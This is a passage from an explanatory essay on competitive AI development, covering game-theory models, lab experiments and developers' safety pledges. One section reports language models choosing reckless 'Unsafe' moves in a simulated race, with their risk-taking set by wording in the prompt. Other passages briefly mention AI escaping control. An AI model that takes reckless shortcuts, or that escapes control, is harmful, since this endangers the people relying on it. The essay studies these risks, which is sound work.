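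Gan adds these up to get a hurdle, the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. For a racing company the hurdle is 8.3% a month, of which 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from the externality and 7.5 from the contest. If a common rule set the same research share for all three companies, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because the companies would then count the whole risk to one another and a delay would not change who wins.

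| | Racing | No contest for the prize | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 55 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 12% | 6% |

These inputs are illustrative, and none of the probabilities is an estimate of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. This method attributes to the contest any speed that discounting and the externality don't explain. If real companies hurry partly because they underestimate the danger, it would wrongly attribute that haste to the contest.

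The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to its gains from speed, including the prize. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, which falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. If full-speed development carries a risk below about 12%, or takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed behaviour. The split is best read as showing that both forces matter.

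Gan's common rule would nearly halt capability research. A milder rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe. If all three companies had to raise their safety share from 5% to 25% of spending, with no limit on speed, the racing companies would spend the other 75% on capabilities, and the risk would fall only to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan argues that it will not slow the race.

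Gan also calculates what happens if one company follows the common rule on its own. Its two rivals slow down somewhat, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. But a single company's decision still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, which in this model contradicts the excuse that stopping alone would change nothing.

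### More companies, more haste

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that competition makes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) more dangerous, even though competition usually serves customers well and governments try to protect it. AGI here means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each firm spends a larger fraction on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

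Gan reaches a similar result with a different model, in which each new company brings its own computing power. The probability of catastrophe in that model is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. With each additional rival, a company has one more competitor to take the prize from and a smaller share of the total danger to worry about.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If a rival causes a catastrophe, a firm suffers whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Each firm would prefer that the race be cancelled for everyone, but has no reason to drop out on its own.

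The critical market size also matters for limits on computing power, which many people propose as a way to slow AI down. In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below that size. When there are few competitors, firms with more resources may spend enough of them on safety to lower the risk.

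Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer course can lead its competitors to slow down too. But in Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is large compared with the rest of the companies' value, speed up if it is small, and don't respond at all in the baseline case. So theory has not settled whether setting an example works, and the answer probably differs between markets.

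Bueno de Mesquita concludes from this work that companies calling for regulation of the whole industry need not be acting purely out of public spirit, because common rules reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Critics who dismiss such calls as self-serving may be right about the motive, but the companies may still be sincere.

Mergers would reduce the number of racers, but they carry a risk that none of these models includes. If only one developer remained, it would have nobody to check it. Katzke and Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that even a superintelligence that stays under control could concentrate enough power to destroy liberal democracy.

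### Which game is it?

Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The main alternative is the stag hunt, the coordination game in the first payoff tables. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, and each will hunt rabbits instead if he doubts the other will help. In a third game, chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve, and a collision is the worst result for both. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, matches the prisoner's dilemma to races for capability, the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices, and chicken to brinkmanship.

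| Game | A company's ranking, best first | What rational rivals do | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both pace, both race, pace alone | Both race | Penalties, or detection fast enough to make cheating unprofitable |
| Stag hunt | Both pace, race alone, both race, pace alone | Both pace or both race, depending on what they expect | Proof that the other side is pacing |
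| Chicken | Race alone, both pace, pace alone, both race | One races and the other gives way | An agreed way of sharing the gains, so that neither side needs to bluff |
| Deadlock | Race alone, both race, both pace, pace alone | Both race | Rules from outside, or a change in beliefs or values |

The game a company is playing can change when its view of the risk changes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two sides who choose whether to build superintelligence. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, everyone dying −9, and nobody building it 0. The first AI to arrive decides the outcome, and if both sides build, each is equally likely to be first.

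If the chance of doom is 5%, building while the rival refrains is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, which is more than the 0 each side gets if both refrain. Each side also does better by building if the other builds, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 20%, the game becomes a stag hunt. Building alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so a side that trusts its rival to refrain will refrain too. A side that expects its rival to build will also build, because building is then worth −1.8 and refraining −2.6.

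The switch comes at a 10% chance of doom because doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If doom were 99 times as bad, the switch would come at 1%. The essay concludes that an agreement could hold at levels of risk that Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly accepted.

It depends heavily on how bad doom is compared with winning, and a reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence could save a decision-maker from dying of old age. On Bostrom's figures from the previous section, someone who stands to gain about 1,360 years of life and to lose 40 would want to build even if the chance of doom were nearly 97%. If the winner would share its medicine with everyone, as Bostrom assumes, such a person would prefer both sides building to neither. That is a deadlock, and there is no collective failure to fix, at least from the players' point of view.

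A longer race can also contain a deadlock in each round. Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment whose payoffs give two reckless players more than two careful ones in any single round. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, while two reckless players can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final disaster. Mutual recklessness therefore leaves both players worse off than mutual caution only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

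Whether rivals race also depends on their relative positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that can each pause or race, with racing assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level and fear each other's victory more than a loss of control, both race. When they fear a loss of control more, they can end up in a stag hunt. Under some conditions, the leading state pauses out of caution and the other takes advantage by racing, which resembles a game of chicken.

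Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of this view leave out many of the risks of racing, including a higher chance of losing control of AI and of a war to stop the leader. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If they are right, a player who races alone gains less than it seems, and the players may be mistaking a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Racing could still make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that a country's conduct affects what its opponents do.

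What Hassabis and Amodei said in January 2026 doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because players in both games prefer that everyone slows down. The only difference is that a player who was sure that rivals had slowed down, and that nobody would catch them cheating, would slow down in a stag hunt but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma. A public interview can't reveal which of these Hassabis and Amodei would do.

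Verification helps in both cases. In a stag hunt, it reassures each side that the others are cooperating, and in a prisoner's dilemma, it lets each side respond to cheating before the cheater has gained much. In the September model's worked example, firms facing a hazard between 3% and 4.5% can cooperate in this second way, since each would speed up if it could hide the change for long enough. But when cheating would benefit a firm even if the others found out quickly, only a penalty will stop it. Verification needs more care in a game of chicken, because a company that proves it has paused also shows its rival that racing won't lead to a collision.

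### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two or three identical players, each treated as a single decision-maker. A real company has investors who expect growth, employees who can leave for a competitor and a chief executive with personal ambitions, and they may disagree about whether to slow down. Governments appear mostly as players in their own races or as a source of rules, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a public project that joins the firms' race and puts safety first. In these models, new companies rarely enter after the race has begun. A pact between three leading developers would look less stable if a fourth could catch up while they waited.

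In these models, safety research also tends to advance at its own speed. In the September model, for example, the threshold rises at the same rate whether firms race or pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum record an argument, common among developers, that safety researchers need more capable AI, both to study and to help with their work. If that is right, slowing capabilities also slows safety research, and pacing helps less than the calculations suggest. Gan's results are sensitive to this. If safety research taught the companies nothing, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not help.

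The calculation also leaves out people outside the industry. The 3% break-even hazard is the point above which two companies would rather pace to protect their own profits. The public would probably want them to pace even at much lower hazards, where racing still suits both firms.

Finally, the firms in the September model know the hazard, but real developers disagree about it by factors of ten or more. Suppose the true hazard in the worked example is 5% a year, high enough that firms who knew it would pace, but both companies believe it is 2%. They will race, and neither verification nor trust would help, because each company thinks it is better for both to race than for both to pace.

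## Do people in experiments race as the theory predicts?

The models in the previous section assume that players choose the best response to their rivals and to the danger. Experimenters have tested this by paying volunteers to play simplified races, or games in which they pool money to prevent a loss to the whole group. Volunteers in the races responded to the size of the danger far less than theory predicts, but they followed the theory more closely in the games about a shared loss.

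### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant ran a company in a "technological race" against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

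Only the winner could suffer a "setback" that wiped out all her points. Its probability was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn by always making the same choice. It also compares the Unsafe choices people made with those the researchers' model predicts. In that model, players gradually copy whichever strategies earn most. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed the model.

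| Risk cap | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 2% | 56% |

The 10% cap is below the break-even risk of about 13% from the previous section, so a pair that races under it is not making a mistake. Only the higher caps create a dilemma. At those caps, always choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival is no longer worthwhile, which makes the game look like a stag hunt, but a player still has a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round race against an always-Safe rival, a player who does this finishes half a step ahead and collects the whole prize. With a 60% cap, her risk is under 7%, and she can expect about 103 points instead of 59.

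Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how they played. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% cap later, and people were somewhat more reckless there.

People were more careful than the model predicts at the lower caps and far more reckless at the highest. By a rough calculation, two players who each chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds at the 90% cap would average about 35 points, when both could have had 59. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since the screen showed each player her current risk in every round. Adding a lot of random behaviour brings the model closer to the data, but the researchers chose the amount of randomness to fit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model,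 pacing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is high enough. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people would stop racing at that point.

### Copying the rival

The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other factors that might explain the choices. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes. In the table, a positive number means that Unsafe became more likely, and the p-value in brackets is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were no real effect. The first two columns come from the paper's main analysis, with and without an adjustment for each player's opening move. The third comes from the analysis the researchers had planned in advance.

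| | Adjusted for opening move | Not adjusted | Planned analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (0.002) | 0.640 (0.001) | 0.282 (0.057) |
| Each step further ahead | −0.296 (0.048) | −0.238 (0.113) | −0.286 (0.064) |
| Added to the effect of a lead if the player's own last choice was Unsafe | 0.466 (0.011) | 0.448 (0.016) | 0.350 (0.083) |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the rival's last move. The coefficient of 0.607 means that a player otherwise equally likely to pick either option picks Unsafe about 65% of the time after her rival has done so. The effect is only half as large in the planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

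The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although the researchers put it in their title. The association is significant at the 5% level in only one of the three analyses, and there it describes a player after a round in which both sides chose Safe. If her own last choice was Unsafe and her rival's was Safe, the second and third rows add up to a small positive number, so being ahead goes with slightly more risk-taking. All the predictors together explain little of the variation in people's choices, and the researchers warn against interpreting any of them as a cause.

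In theory, companies need to do something close to copying their rivals if they are to hold each other to a slower pace. The players copied restraint as well as recklessness, which suggests that if one developer visibly slows down, others might follow. But these players saw every move their rival made, and companies can hide theirs.

The experiment also omits the externality that matters most in the models, because only the winner can suffer a setback and it harms nobody else. At the 90% cap, the model's best strategy is to trail slightly and let the rival take the gamble, but trailing would not protect a player from an AI that killed everyone. If a setback could harm everyone, volunteers might be more careful for fear of hurting others, or less careful because a rival's recklessness could ruin them however safely they played.

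### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues published results from seven language models playing the same game. Several were small, cheap versions rather than their makers' best. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but its choices depended much less than people's did on what its rival had just done.

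Each model's play also varied less than people's. The researchers sorted the histories of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the 10% cap and almost never at the 90% cap. It therefore responded to the danger much more sharply than people did, while GPT-5-nano hardly responded to it.

Describing the company's executive in the prompt as a risk-taker instead of a very cautious person raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, differences in measured risk tolerance had almost no effect. A company that let AI agents choose its pace might therefore end up with whatever attitude to risk someone had written into the agents' instructions.

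It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran a full comprehension test on only one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its play also changed in some versions of the game when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with letters. In races with three to five players, the two OpenAI models did not become steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew. This is weak evidence against the theory that more companies means more haste, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

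### When the whole group loses

Researchers studying climate change had already built games in which everybody suffers if the group fails. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), groups of six had to build up a common fund of €120. Each player started with €40 and paid in nothing, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reached the target, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

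If everyone paid the fair share of €20, each player kept €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €4 at the highest risk, which was 90%, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Paying was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later paper whose experiment reused the design.

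At that risk the game resembles a stag hunt, since no player could raise €120 alone and paying made sense only for someone who expected the others to pay. Talking helps somewhat. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication made no difference to determined free riders, but it made cooperative players more willing to keep paying after the group had fallen short.

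### Not knowing where the danger starts

Unlike Milinski's players, who knew exactly how much they had to save, AI developers don't know how capable a system must be before it escapes control. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how well people cooperate when they are unsure where the danger starts.

In one experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought by anyone paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. The students announced non-binding pledges before they bought.

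When groups knew the threshold, eight of ten reached it. In each of the other two, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups bought 77 on average. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it.

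Cooperation failed because of what the last chip was worth to its buyer. After the €0.05 she got back, it cost her €0.95. If the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip cut the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. Buying it paid off for her only if

€15 / *R* > €0.95,

so the range had to be narrower than about 16 chips. The group as a whole gained from buying that chip even when the range was 100, because it protected ten people, but the buyer paid for it alone.

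In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether cooperation broke down near 16. They report results from 500 students, with ten groups for each range. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, not a replication.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
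|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The theory correctly predicted where cooperation would fail, but it also predicted that students beyond that point would buy nothing, and they bought quite a lot. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such experiments and notes that an uncertain threshold is still better than none, because people make some effort to stay clear of it.

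Developers face much worse uncertainty than these students, who knew the range and the odds within it. Tests that showed more precisely which capabilities are dangerous could make restraint easier to sustain. However, a small improvement might achieve nothing, since narrowing the range from 30 chips to 20 in the table didn't help any group avoid catastrophe.

The same formula gives some grounds for hope, because the critical range grows with the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the critical range would have been about 158 chips, and full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even if the threshold could fall anywhere between 100 and 200. Developers who fear for their own lives have far more than €15 to lose. But no group in these experiments faced such a loss, so this remains a prediction.

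### From volunteers to companies

The Prolific participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and the Magdeburg students played for a few euros. People may take risks with £2 that they would never take with their lives. They may also give up a few euros for strangers more readily than a founder would give up the lead in a market worth billions. We therefore can't infer how often companies cut corners from the 56% of Unsafe choices. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the collapse in cooperation once the threshold became uncertain, are more likely to carry over.

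The volunteers also differed from the people who run AI companies. The Magdeburg players were students, while the Prolific players were 28 years old on average and 44% of them were South African. Each decided alone and within minutes. A company has analysts who can work out the payoffs, which might bring its choices closer to the theory, but it also has investors who may punish it for slowing down. The players in the race were anonymous and could not talk to each other, whereas the heads of the leading developers meet and sign joint statements.

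The race experiment has a prize for the winner, and the climate games have a catastrophe for everyone. None of these experiments has both, although in Gan's calculations the two forces multiply each other.

### Experts at the table

A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising combines both in one game and lets players negotiate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the United States, China and technology companies such as Microsoft or Baidu, and race towards "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game. Each turn, every team divides up its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides the results. Each team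 has its own conditions for victory, but all the teams can also lose together.

The players knew far more about AI than the volunteers did. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and four of the games were for AI companies.

The companies usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Teams tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies usually cooperated only after a government stepped in, either by partnering with them or by nationalising them. Deception was common even when there was an agreement to slow down. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate.

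These observations fit the models' predictions about the dangers of hidden progress, but they are weak evidence that real companies and states would behave the same way. They come from the recollections of three facilitators who designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. The facilitators kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games and don't report how often each outcome occurred. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its rules may steer players towards the dangers its designers had in mind.

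After almost 200 hours of play, the facilitators wrote that they had become much more worried about a race, and especially about a war over AI. They had also become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

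## Why can rivals not simply promise to slow down?

Rivals have reason to doubt a promise to slow down if the side making it would gain by breaking it. In the Intelligence Rising games, teams often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. Economists and international relations scholars have studied this commitment problem since the 1950s, and their work explains how two sides can both want a deal, understand each other perfectly and still fail to make one.

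### Binding oneself

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he just says he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller must accept his price or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller cannot reach the third party and pay him to cancel it.

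The buyer binds himself to get a better price, but people also need to bind themselves so that others will deal with them at all. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This is a privilege because few people would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its contracts.

A promise is also weak if nobody can check it. If a country promises to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can reliably tell whether it has done so. Schelling similarly argued that threats lose force when they leave room for judgement, because both sides will want to find an excuse not to carry them out. A pledge to pause if an AI model becomes "too dangerous" could be hard to check and also leave room for such excuses.

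Even people whose goals never change can have trouble keeping to a plan. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain. It would like to promise never to build flood defences there, so that nobody builds houses. But once houses are standing, building the defences is the best choice. Builders foresee this, so they put up the houses, and the government protects them. This happens even though the government considers the whole future each time it decides, because people act today on what they expect it to do later.

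A pledge to pause AI development seems to have the same problem that Kydland and Prescott identified in economic policy. A company benefits as soon as it makes the pledge, because rivals may copy it and researchers who worry about safety may want to work there. Years later, when its models become dangerous enough to trigger the pause, it already has those benefits. If its rivals are still racing, its best choice may then be to continue. Rivals who foresee this have no reason to slow down because of the pledge.

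### Why a deal that beats fighting can still fail

War destroys things that both sides would rather share. So why do rational states ever fight? Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), considered two states that dispute $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth

0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each side. Both sides prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of what is at stake, both prefer any deal that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon called this the bargaining range.

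Rivals who misjudge their chances of winning can miss deals that would leave both better off than fighting. If each state were sure it would win, each would demand at least $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. States also have reasons to bluff about their strength, just as companies have reasons to hide their progress. But a deal can fail even when both sides are fully informed.

Suppose the $100 arrives every year and a war would permanently cut it by a fifth. Each state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but from next year A's chance will be 80%.

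| | A's expected income per year | B's expected income per year |
|---|---|---|
| War now | $40 | $40 |
| Even split that both keep to for ever | $50 | $50 |
| Peace, once A is stronger | At least $64 | At most $36 |

Both states would prefer a permanent even split to war now. But once A is stronger, it can expect $64 a year from fighting (80% of the remaining $80), so it will no longer accept $50. B can foresee this. Even if A gives B the whole $100 this year to keep the peace, B does better by fighting now if it values a dollar next year at more than about 94 cents today.

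Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this happens. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. For patient states in an example like this one, the condition is

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. With *d* at 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough, and A's chance rises by 30. The shift also has to be rapid. If it took ten years, A could make large concessions in the meantime, and B would have to be much more patient to prefer war.

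Fearon stressed that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, even if it doesn't expect A to invade. Reassuring B about A's intentions does little good, because B already understands them. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but doubts that it caused the war by itself. One remedy he discusses is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers once did by letting their rivals make matching territorial gains.

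### When a short lead decides the bargaining

The first state to build superintelligence might gain power much faster than Russia did. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this case and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly warns that the United States or China might fear subjugation if it thought the other was about to succeed, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

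*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that this would be hard, and could require technical breakthroughs, if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. The paper considers it more realistic that adversaries would be unsure, in which case partial reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking.

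Fearon and Powell wrote about states, so applying their argument to companies is an inference. Racing resembles war in that it endangers what both sides want to keep. Suppose a leading developer, close to recursive self-improvement, offers to share its future profits and safety decisions with a rival that agrees to slow down. If the leader then became far more capable, the rival would have little power to make it honour the deal. The rival may therefore prefer to race now, while it can still catch up.

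The same formula suggests that the danger of racing can make a deal easier to keep. If racing is expected to destroy 10% of what is at stake, a shift in power of just over 11 points is enough to break the deal. If racing is expected to destroy half, no shift is large enough. This supports the view in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which states would do better to cooperate because racing is so dangerous. However, the paper argues that no realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

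Companies have one advantage over states because courts can enforce contracts between them. But Schelling noted that firms may be unable to reach an agreement that the law will not enforce, such as one on prices. A pact to hold back new products might also be unenforceable. AI developers have mostly made their promises to the public instead, in documents they write and revise themselves.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

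Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

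Anthropic (2026) explains that it hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It expected that one company could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone, but hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

Some of this worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, which include filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it describes the cost as reasonable. It has also applied safeguards when it wasn't sure that a model had crossed a threshold. So the company has kept its promises when doing so was fairly cheap.

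It has also changed the policy repeatedly. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI research. But it also allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. A model's ability to replicate itself and act on its own would now prompt further checks instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

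In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned the unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company gave several reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
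- **Slow governments.** American policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety has gained little traction at the federal level.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A report by the research organisation RAND found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.
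- **Competition.** If careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

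Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all AI developers' safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

People also dispute what the company had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the change, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. The new policy largely settles the question, because in it Anthropic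 writes that it had committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did.

### What happens to the promises when a rival is careless

Anthropic replaced its unconditional commitment with promises that depend on what its competitors do. These promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

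| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
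| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second promise applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is strong enough. If every developer adopted the same terms, each could wait for proof that the others were being careful before slowing down.

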